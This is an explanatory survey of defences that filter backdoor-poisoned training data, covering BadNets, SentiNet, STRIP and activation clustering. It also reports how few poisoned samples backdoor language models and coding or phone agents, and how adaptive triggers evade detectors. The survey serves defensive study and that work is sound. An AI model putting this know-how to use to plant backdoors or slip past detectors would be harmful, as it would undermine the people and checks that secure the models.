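# Filtering backdoored training samples by a model's own internal signals

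## Backdoors in training data and what a filter has to do

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained machine-learning model give an attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On every other input, the model behaves as its owner expects. An attacker can create a backdoor without touching the model, by planting a small number of altered samples, called poisoned samples, in its training data. This is called data poisoning. A filter removes suspected poisoned samples from a training set. One family of filters identifies them by measuring how a model trained on the suspect data responds to each sample. Research on these filters began in 2018 with small image classifiers. The threat now extends to programming assistants. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run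 an attacker's code.

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which attacked a system that locates and classifies US traffic signs. The dataset had 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. Gu and colleagues copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained an unmodified network on the dataset with these copies added. The network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

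Ordinary testing would not have revealed this model's backdoor, because the test images would contain no yellow squares. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the baseline, and was sometimes slightly below it.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

In *BadNets*, the attacker is a contractor hired to train a customer's model, who may change the data, the training settings or the finished weights before returning it. Filtering can't help that customer, who never handles the poisoned data. Work on filters therefore assumes a weaker attacker. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assume the attacker can alter some fraction of the training samples and their labels, but not the training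 process or the final model. This attacker could be a malicious data curator, a crowdworker or a compromised data source. The stop-sign attack fits this restriction well enough, since Gu and colleagues planted that backdoor through the data.

In dirty-label poisoning, the label is visibly wrong, as when a stop sign is labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters samples that already belong to the target class (the label that triggered inputs are meant to receive) and leaves their labels correct. Sometimes the attacker has no other option. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. They are also much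 harder to spot by eye. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that human inspectors were good at recognising mislabelled samples, though they missed many, but did only about as well as random selection when the attacker had changed only the image.

The poison rate measures the size of an attack as a share of either the whole training set or the target class. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, has 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes. If an attacker alters 500 images in one class, the poison rate is 1% of the whole set and 10% of that class. Many filters examine one class at a time, so whether they work often depends on the rate within the target class. An attack can succeed with few altered images. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a filter, tested a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 that succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 poisoned images,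 or 0.1% of the whole set and 10% of the target class.

The defender has the whole suspect dataset, including labels, and can train any model on it. In the threat model of Yang and colleagues, the defender knows nothing about the attack, including whether there is one, how many samples it altered, what the trigger looks like, or which class it targets. Usually, the defender first trains a model on all the suspect data, including any poisoned samples, then runs each sample through this model to compute a suspicion score. The defender discards the samples whose scores pass a threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

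A run-time detector, unlike a filter, flags suspicious inputs to a model already in use, so its output is a decision to accept or reject a query. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) places filtering before the final training and run-time detection after deployment. A filter can compare thousands of samples that share a label, whereas a run-time detector may have to judge a single input. But the filter is at a disadvantage because the model has already fitted the samples it must judge, both clean and poisoned.

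Detectors that test inputs at run time, such as *SentiNet* (2018) and *STRIP* (2019), are also easy to use on training data, however. The first filters for training sets were activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, but later researchers have often used run-time detectors for this too. *IBD-PSC* (2024) presents a run-time detector and uses it to remove samples poisoned by three attacks from CIFAR-10. After retraining, fewer than 0.5% of triggered images produced the attacker's label.

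### The signals inside a model

A neural network processes an image in layers. Layer *i* takes the numbers aᵢ₋₁ from the layer before, multiplies them by learned weights wᵢ, adds learned offsets bᵢ and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The values a layer computes for an image are its activations, and the vector of activations at a chosen layer, usually one of the last, is the model's **representation** of the image. There is direct evidence that a backdoor can affect these activations. When Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that were active only if the trigger was present. They had the trigger, so they could compare images with and without it, but a defender has to find the same difference without knowing which images to compare.

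The final layer converts the activations into **output probabilities**, one per class, which add up to one. The **loss** measures how badly these probabilities fit the label in the dataset. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to that label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Models generally learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones, so a low loss suggests that a sample may be poisoned. However, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean samples end training with losses as low as those of poisoned samples, and that no fixed loss threshold can be relied on to separate the two exactly.

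The **gradient** is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It shows which way a sample would push the weights at the next training step. Two samples with the same loss can push the weights in different directions, so the gradient contains information that the loss does not. Some filters use the slope with respect to the activations instead.

A filter can also disturb the input or the network and measure how much the output changes. Blurring a clean photograph of a speed-limit sign may well change the model's answer, but if the photograph contains a strong trigger, the answer may stay the same.

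All of these signals count as evidence of poison only under some assumption about the attack. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without such an assumption, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, a yellow square that always appears with the label "speed limit" predicts that label, just as the printed number does. A filter therefore has to assume something about the trigger, for instance that it is the strongest feature in its class or that the model learns it unusually fast. An attacker who can break the assumption can usually get past the filter.

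### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Most of these filters are unsupervised in some sense, but the word can refer to three separate conditions.

**The filter has to work without examples of the attack.** This is the weakest condition, and it follows from the threat model, in which the defender has no trigger and no sample known to be poisoned.

**No clean reference data.** The defender has no set of samples known to be free of poison. This is a much stronger condition, and many filters fail it because they use a clean set to learn what normal signals look like. Zeng and colleagues note that less than 1% of the dataset can be enough for some defences, but the set does have to be clean. They tested a detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned samples when given 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 3.11% after they replaced one of those images with a poisoned one. Anyone who picks 100 random images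 from a web-scraped dataset as a reference set risks including a poisoned image.

**A filter has to work without knowledge of the poison rate or the target class.** Suspicion scores alone do not determine the threshold for discarding samples. If the defender knows that 500 samples are poisoned, discarding the 500 most suspicious ones is a natural choice. Otherwise the defender needs another way to set the threshold.

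A method can meet one of the last two conditions and fail the other. Activation clustering needs no trusted data, but one of its tests requires the defender to assume a maximum poisoned share for a class. *SCR* needs neither the poison rate nor the target class, but by default it uses 30 clean images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so this comes to 3,000 images, or 6% of the training set. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) checked twelve earlier defences and found that each needed clean data, a hand-set threshold, or both.

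These conditions also affect how to read published results. When Yang and colleagues compared *SCR* with an older filter, *SPECTRE*, they gave *SPECTRE* the target class and the exact number of poisoned samples, which no real defender would have.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that a filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Many papers summarise this trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the curve of the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

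If 1% of 50,000 training samples are poisoned, a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 475 of the 500 poisoned samples and misses 25. It also discards 2,475 of the 49,500 clean samples, so about 16% of the 2,950 samples it removes are poisoned.

The low precision comes from the scarcity of poison. With poison rate *p*, true positive rate *T* and false positive rate *F*,

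precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

and when *p* is small, the clean term dominates the denominator. Even a filter that caught all 500 poisoned samples would have a precision of only 17% at the same false positive rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins: the false alarm rate is what limits them. The table keeps the true positive rate at 95% and varies the rest.

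| Poison rate (whole set) | False positive rate | Poisoned samples left | Clean samples discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 250 | 2,250 | 68% |
| 1% | 5% | 25 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 25 | 495 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 25 | about 50 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2 or 3 | about 2,500 | 2% |

Finding the target class first greatly reduces the number of clean samples a filter discards. If the 500 poisoned samples share a label with 5,000 clean ones, and the filter acts only on that label, a 5% false positive rate discards 250 clean samples instead of 2,475, and precision rises to about 66%.

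The effect of losing clean samples varies. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that removing 10% of a large collection of captioned images had no significant effect on the retrained model's ordinary performance. On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues' filter caught every sample poisoned by the *BadNets* attack but also flagged 15.6% of the clean ones, roughly 7,000 images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 88.4% to 81.4%.

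The 25 poisoned samples left behind are the more serious problem, because the defender is about to train a new model on them. The damage is measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. (Researchers can compute this rate because they planted the trigger themselves, but a defender cannot.) Even 25 samples among some 47,000 may still have an effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a backdoor that produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.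 In these experiments and in others on fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the data.

Twenty-five poisoned documents may not be enough to create a backdoor. In the same pretraining experiments 100 documents failed, so there is a minimum, which presumably depends on the trigger and the task. The image results support this. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, *SCR* removed an average of 99.7% of the poison, and the attack success rate after retraining averaged 0.54%. Pal and colleagues got a much worse result against an attack that blends a faint second picture into each poisoned image. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the whole set poisoned, their filter caught 93.5% of the poisoned samples and flagged only 0.3% of the clean ones. The retrained model still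 gave the attacker's label on 89% of triggered images, down from nearly 100%.

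## SentiNet and STRIP: testing an input by disturbing it, 2018 to 2019

SentiNet and STRIP are run-time detectors for a defender who, like the *BadNets* customer, has a finished model but not its training data. They disturb each incoming image and measure how the model's prediction changes. SentiNet cuts out the part of the image that most supports the prediction and pastes it onto other images, while STRIP blends the whole image with others. Both methods, like later perturbation filters for training sets, assume that a trigger outweighs the rest of the image.

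### Why a trigger tends to dominate

An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any image, such as one sticker for every stop sign or one pair of glasses for every face, because that makes the attack easy to carry out. Such a trigger has to outweigh the rest of any image it appears in. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call this the trigger's dominance in *Demon in the Variant* and argue that several defences of the time, including SentiNet and STRIP, depended on it.

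Tang and colleagues also measured this on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes. They pasted a box onto 200 images from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, changed their labels to the target class and trained a network on the full set. Although the box had appeared on only one kind of sign in training, the network gave the target label to 54.6% of images when the box was added to signs from all classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, the figure was 67.1% when they came from one class and 95.8% when they came from ten, so using more classes raised it more than using more images did.

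Tang and colleagues then put the box on random images that belonged to no class. In every version of the experiment, the model assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target class. The trigger dominated less when it competed with a real sign. A model that had learned the trigger from 200 images of one class classified the image by the sign instead of the box almost half the time.

A defender can look for a dominant trigger without knowing what it is. When an image is combined with a second picture, a dominant trigger keeps its influence on the model's answer, while the features of a clean photograph lose much of theirs. The test needs only the model, the suspect image and some other images, and it should get easier as the attack gets stronger.

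### SentiNet: cutting out the suspect region

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is designed to detect attacks that occupy one small area of an image and work on many different images. These include backdoors triggered by a sticker and adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to fool a model that has no backdoor. SentiNet treats both alike because it tests only how a region affects the model's answers.

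**Class proposals.** The procedure starts with the model's prediction for the whole image, say "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square on it. The trigger is small, so the model should still recognise a stop sign when it is given a part of the image without the square. Chou and colleagues divide the image into segments with selective search, an algorithm that proposes regions from edges and patterns, and run the model on each segment. They keep the two classes that the model predicts most confidently, excluding the original prediction. Two is slightly more than the average number of classes in an ImageNet photograph, about 1.5.

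**Heat maps.** The next step is to find the part of the image that supports each class. SentiNet does this with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, devised as a way to explain a network's decisions. The convolutional layers of an image classifier produce stacks of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly a learned feature appears at each position. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, let *Z* be the number of positions in the grid, and let *s* be the model's score for the chosen class before it converts scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the score with respect to the values in that map:

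αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

A large positive weight means that more of feature *k* would raise the score. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose two maps have weights 2 and −1. At a position where their values are 3 and 1, the heat map has the value 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where their values are 0.5 and 2, the sum is −1, so the heat map has the value 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative sums to 0 because those positions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the method located objects less well without this step.

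SentiNet converts the heat map into a mask by keeping the positions above 15% of the maximum, which in this example means above 0.75. Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same threshold to draw boxes around objects. The heat map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the feature maps. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the feature maps are 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

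**Subtracting masks.** The mask for the model's answer can cover both the trigger and unrelated parts of the image. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, from a face-recognition network, it covered the trigger and the person's face. They therefore compute a mask for each of the two proposed classes and subtract it from the original mask. This leaves the area that supports "speed limit" but not "stop sign". They also keep the original mask, so each image yields up to three regions to test.

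Chou and colleagues paste each region onto 100 clean images and count how many the model then assigns to the suspect image's class. A trigger should cause the model to assign most of them to that class, which a small piece of an ordinary object seldom does.

A large region can cause errors simply by covering the object underneath. To control for this, Chou and colleagues repeat the test with the region's content replaced by an inert pattern, usually random noise, and record the model's average confidence. Confidence stays high when the region is small, because the noise hides little, and falls when the region is large. A region is suspicious if it changes many answers but noise of the same shape barely lowers the model's confidence.

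SentiNet plots each image with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the number of changed answers on the vertical axis. Attacks gather at the top right. Chou and colleagues set the boundary using only clean images, whereas training a classifier to separate the two groups would also have required examples of attacks. They divide the horizontal axis into intervals, take the highest clean points in each and fit a curve to them. A few clean points still lie above the curve, and their average distance from it becomes the tolerance. The detector flags an image if its point lies above the curve by more than this tolerance.

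Chou and colleagues tested two backdoored models and one ordinary model, counting only the attacked images that had fooled the model.

| Model and attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, backdoor added by altering weights | 365 of 368 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
| Road signs, backdoor from poisoned data | 114 of 134 (85%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
| ImageNet classifier, digital patch | 333 of 338 (98.5%) | 4.8% |
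| ImageNet classifier, printed patch on video | 93.7% of 541 frames | 9.8% of 610 frames |

The face-recognition network was "trojaned", meaning its attacker implanted the backdoor by modifying a finished network. The video showed a banana, sometimes with a printed patch beside it that made the model output "toaster". The road-sign detector came from *BadNets*, this time with a yellow flower as the trigger.

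The road-sign result is the worst of the four and the only one with a backdoor planted through training data, which is the case that matters for a filter. If 1% of a training set were poisoned, the road-sign rates would give a precision of about 6%, compared with about 80% for the face-model rates.

Chou and colleagues think the likely cause is the heat map. Grad-CAM reads from a layer with a 12 by 12 grid in the road-sign network and a 16 by 16 grid in the face network, so each road-sign cell covers nearly 1.8 times as large a share of the image. A coarser mask is more likely to include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger, which SentiNet then pastes onto other images along with it. These parts can weaken the trigger's effect and lower the model's confidence. The explanation is plausible, but the two networks also differ in architecture, task and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate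 the effect of the grid.

Later evidence on Grad-CAM is mixed. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used 36 backdoored ImageNet models to test seven methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They drew a box around the highlighted area, restored the original pixels inside it and checked whether the model returned to the correct class. With a 40-pixel square trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM passed this test every time on ResNet-50 but only 13% of the time on VGG-16, where it tended to highlight only a small part of the trigger.

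SentiNet still did well on the two VGG-16 models among the three networks in its evaluation, possibly because it doesn't need the whole trigger. Lin and colleagues found that a leftover piece of a trigger could be enough to keep the model's prediction wrong, so a fragment pasted onto another image may also be enough to change the prediction for that image. A mask that is too small might then do less harm than one that is too large.

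SentiNet is slow. Chou and colleagues put its total running time at about 2.5 seconds per image, most of it spent on selective search. At that speed, one machine would need about 35 hours to process 50,000 images.

### STRIP: blending the whole image

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) dropped the search for a region in *STRIP*, short for "strong intentional perturbation". The method makes *N* copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a set the defender holds. It then runs all the blends through the model.

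Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They stamped a nine-pixel square on 600 training images and labelled them all "7". The trained model gave varying answers when they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. After they stamped the square on the same 8, the model classified every blend with those four digits as a 7.

STRIP measures this with Shannon entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several classes and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. If the model gives class *i* the probability pᵢ on blend *n*, the entropy of that blend in bits is

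Hₙ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the score of the incoming image is the average over all blends:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

If the model splits its prediction evenly between two classes, the entropy is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. If it gives one class 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bit. With ten classes, the maximum is 3.32 bits, when all ten are equally likely. A score near zero therefore means that the model gave one class nearly all the probability on almost every blend, which is suspicious.

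STRIP's score averages the model's uncertainty within each blend and ignores disagreement between blends, so it doesn't quite measure the randomness of the predicted classes, which is how Gao and colleagues describe it. Suppose the model is 99% sure that the first blend is a 5, 99% sure that the second is a 3, and so on. The predictions all differ, as they should for a clean image, but the score is only about 0.08 bit. STRIP therefore works to the extent that the model is unsure about blends of two clean images.

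The defender uses clean images to set the threshold, and treats any image that scores below it as triggered. To do this, the defender scores a number of clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores and decides what share of clean images to reject by mistake (the false rejection rate, or false positive rate). For a rate of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 experiment the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bit and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold should be about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gao and colleagues report 0.28.

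Each STRIP experiment used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blends per image. The table gives the results at a false rejection rate of 1%.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
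| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small trigger, the lowest score for a clean image was 0.029 bits, and the highest for a triggered image was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit. On MNIST with the square trigger, a 1% false rejection rate gave a miss rate of 1.85%, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that this rate always kept misses below 1%. Getting the miss rate below 1% required a false rejection rate of 3%, which gave a miss rate of 0.75%.

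The low clean scores on MNIST probably explain this. The model often gives one class a high probability even when two digits overlap, so the threshold has to be very close to zero. If the model divides its probability between two classes, a triggered image falls below the MNIST threshold only when the target class gets at least about 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, with the small trigger, about 95% is enough. The normal fit also works poorly this close to zero. For a false rejection rate of 0.05%, it gives a negative threshold, even though entropy is never negative.

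STRIP detects triggers more reliably when the model is better. When Gao and colleagues replaced the small MNIST network with an eight-layer one, STRIP missed none of the images with the square at a false rejection rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, at the same false rejection rate, it missed 0.6% with a shallow network whose accuracy was about 70%, and none with a deeper network. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more strongly and is also more sensitive to disturbances of a clean image.

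They also found that for most of the triggered images that STRIP missed, the trigger had lost its effect and the model didn't give the attacker's label. Such misses do little harm in a run-time detector, but a filter that made them would leave mislabelled samples containing the trigger in the training set.

STRIP is much faster than SentiNet. On GTSRB, about 10 blends were enough for every triggered image to score below every clean one. A defender has no triggered images to check this with, so Gao and colleagues suggest increasing *N* until the spread of the clean scores stops changing much. With 10 blends, the test added about 6 milliseconds per image to a normal prediction time of 4.6 milliseconds. At that rate, testing 50,000 images would take about five minutes. However, these images were only 32 pixels wide, and SentiNet's timings came from a much larger network.

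SentiNet also needs more access to the model than STRIP does, because Grad-CAM uses the model's internal activations and gradients, whereas STRIP uses only its output probabilities. A defender who trains a model in order to filter a dataset has all of these, so the difference matters less to them than to a customer who can only query someone else's model.

### The need for clean images

Both methods are run-time detectors that need clean images. SentiNet pastes regions onto these images and uses them to fit its boundary, while STRIP uses them for blending and for setting its threshold. The methods are unsupervised only in the sense that they need no example of the attack and don't need to know the target class or the poison rate.

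This is a modest requirement for the customer in *BadNets*. Gao and colleagues assume that the customer has kept some validation images that the attacker never touched. A defender with only a web-scraped dataset may have no such images, and the methods would probably behave differently if the reference set were contaminated.

SentiNet fits its curve to the highest points among the supposedly clean images. A triggered image in this group would land at the top right of the graph and could pull the curve up over the area where triggered images fall. STRIP fits a mean and a standard deviation, which one bad image affects less. The CIFAR-10 scores above have a mean of 0.97 bit and a standard deviation of 0.30. If one image in a reference set of 100 is triggered and scores zero, the threshold falls from about 0.27 to about 0.23, still far above the scores of triggered images. But if ten are triggered,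 the mean falls, the standard deviation rises, and the threshold drops below zero, so STRIP would flag nothing.

### Triggers that do not dominate

Chou and colleagues list large triggers as a limitation of SentiNet. As a patch grows, the noise that replaces it in the control test hides more of each clean image. This lowers the model's confidence and moves the attack's point left on the graph, towards the clean images. If a patch covered more than about 35% of the image, an attacker could make it transparent enough for the point to drop below the boundary while the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time.

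Gao and colleagues present STRIP as the answer to this problem because it doesn't have to cut anything out. They spread a Hello Kitty picture over whole CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, and STRIP still separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. The margin was small, with a lowest clean score of 0.0035 bit and a highest triggered score of 0.0024. STRIP also worked on a small trigger at 90% transparency, missing 0.1% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

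Later comparisons are less favourable to STRIP. *NCCR* (2025) reports that it has a detection score of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against *BadNets* triggers, where 1 is the best possible. The score falls to 0.74 against an attack that blends a second picture into the image, 0.68 against one that uses artificial reflections and 0.65 against one that adds a faint wave pattern. The results on GTSRB are similar. This is probably because STRIP's blending weakens a faint, spread-out trigger along with the rest of the picture, while a solid patch remains visible. The Hello Kitty test shows that some spread-out triggers survive blending, but one success is weak evidence that STRIP can detect them in general.

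The same pattern appears in audio. STRIP carries over easily, since a defender can mix one recording with another. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a defence for speech recognition, adds disturbances to the waveform and also sets its entropy threshold from clean samples. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP against seven attacks on a network that identifies speakers. Its AUROC was at least 99.97% against three triggers that add a sound to the recording, such as a fixed tone. It was only about 76% against a trigger that changes the emotional tone of the voice and another that imitates the echo of a particular room. These two triggers alter the whole recording, and their effect may not survive when a second voice is mixed in.

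Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, found an even larger gap when they adapted STRIP to agents that operate a phone by reading screenshots and choosing where to click. At a false positive rate of about 1%, STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps in which an icon in the corner of the screen made the agent click a fixed point. It caught at most 16.9% for each of four other backdoors. One of those four used the same icon in the same place but made the agent type the attacker's text instead of clicking. A visible, localised trigger is therefore not enough for STRIP to work, because the kind of output also matters.

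Kou and colleagues kept the idea of dominance but changed the test. In a clean step, the user's instruction determines the action, so a different instruction should lead to a different action. In a triggered step, either the instruction no longer determines the action or some region of the screen affects it unusually strongly. Their detector measures both effects. At a target false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 89.8% and 100% of triggered steps for each of the five backdoors. It also needs clean data, and it performed noticeably worse on the hardest backdoor when calibrated on only 200 clean steps.

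Both teams also tested attackers who knew the defence and tried to evade it. Evading SentiNet generally made a patch less effective. An attack on STRIP closed the entropy gap and still succeeded 99.95% of the time, but it gave clean images abnormally high scores that a defender could notice.

Source-specific backdoors, whose triggers work only on images from certain classes, are a more basic problem for both methods. The model has not learned to give the attacker's label when such a trigger appears on an image from any other class. Chou and colleagues defer triggers that work only on specific images to future research, and Gao and colleagues exclude source-specific backdoors from their threat model.

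Tang and colleagues tested both detectors on source-specific backdoors in GTSRB and gave them advantages that no real defender would have. For STRIP, they blended each suspect image only with clean images from the class on which the trigger worked. To catch 95% of the triggered images, STRIP still had to flag 54.2% of the clean ones. For SentiNet, they supplied the exact trigger as the region to paste, so the detector didn't have to search for it. The triggered images still fell among the clean ones on SentiNet's graph.

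## Activation clustering and spectral signatures, 2018

In November 2018, a month before *SentiNet* appeared, two research groups published filters that clean a training set without any clean reference data. Both filters train a network on the suspect data and then compare the representations of samples that share a label. If an attacker has poisoned a class, its samples should form two groups in representation space, one clean and one poisoned, a tendency called latent separation. To detect it, activation clustering divides each class in two, while spectral signatures ranks the samples of each class along a single direction and discards the most extreme.

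### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues reasoned that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of that sign's features, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the stop sign's features together with the sticker. The activations just before the output should therefore differ between the two samples.

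The filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one long vector.
3. Sort the vectors by label and treat each class separately from here on.
4. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions in the data that vary independently of one another.
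5. Divide the class into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle.

The fourth step is needed because near and far points are hard to distinguish by distance when vectors have very many entries. Using 6, 10 or 14 components gave roughly equal results. Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because adding the earlier layers made detection worse on MNIST's handwritten digits.

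The MNIST test of activation clustering used poisoned images with a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner. Each was labelled as the next digit up, with 9s labelled as 0s. Every class was therefore a target class, and 10% of the images in each class were poisoned. Activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned. The same procedure applied to raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, while labelling every image clean would have been right for 90%. When a third of each class was poisoned, accuracy with raw pixels rose to 90.8%, but accuracy with activations was still close to perfect.

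Chen and colleagues repeated the *BadNets* stop-sign attack on LISA, a dataset of US traffic signs. The filter made no mistakes when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. They could not test it at 10% or below because the network failed to learn the backdoor at those rates. The method also worked on film reviews.

Chen and colleagues tested whether 2-means might split a varied class along some natural division and leave the poison mixed in. They merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the filter still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. They also poisoned the class of warning signs, which ranges from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with both stop signs and speed limit signs. The filter made no mistakes on that class.

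### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

2-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues proposed three tests to tell whether either cluster is poison.

In reclassification after exclusion, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster's samples. Let *l* be the number that receive their dataset label, and *p* the number that receive the most common other label. If *l*/*p* is below 1, the cluster counts as poisoned, and the other label is probably the class the images came from. The test depends on a network without the backdoor assigning poisoned images to another class. This holds for dirty-label poisoning, but the network may well give clean-label samples their dataset label, so they pass the test. The extra training also takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*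 (2019), a review of defences, calls the test impractical when there are many classes.

A clean class tends to split into two clusters of similar size, whereas a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The defender therefore assumes a maximum poisoned share for any class and flags any cluster whose share is smaller. This needs no retraining, but *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that it works only if the true poisoned share is below the assumed maximum.

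The **silhouette score** is a standard measure of how well clusters fit the data. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all points. It approaches 1 for tight, widely separated clusters and 0 for overlapping ones. A high score suggests that the class contains two groups. The defender then discards the smaller one, assuming that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

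Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on ten classes, with and without poison.

| Measure | Poisoned classes | Same classes, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio, *l*/*p* | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of class in smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Reclassification is clearly the best of these at separating poisoned classes from clean ones, with a wide gap on either side of 1. Relative size barely separates them. The 29% comes from the warning signs, 30% of which were poisoned, but two clean MNIST classes also split 30 to 70. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. A threshold of 0.12 would have cleared every clean class but missed two poisoned ones, including the warning signs, which scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

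A person can also check a cluster by looking at the average of its images. In the poisoned "0" class, one cluster's average looked like a 0 and the other's looked like a 9. Once the defender knows the source class, they can correct the labels and continue training the same network instead of starting over. On MNIST with 33% poison, this took 14 passes through the corrected samples, while training a new network took 80 passes through the full dataset. The error rate for each digit, measured on clean and poisoned data together, fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

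### Why representations separate what pixels do not

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes three of them. Two clean photographs of birds can differ in nearly all 3,072, so the ordinary variation within a class obscures the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, the second of the two papers, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried their filter directly on images and found the signal too weak to detect, even when they turned off the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger around during training.

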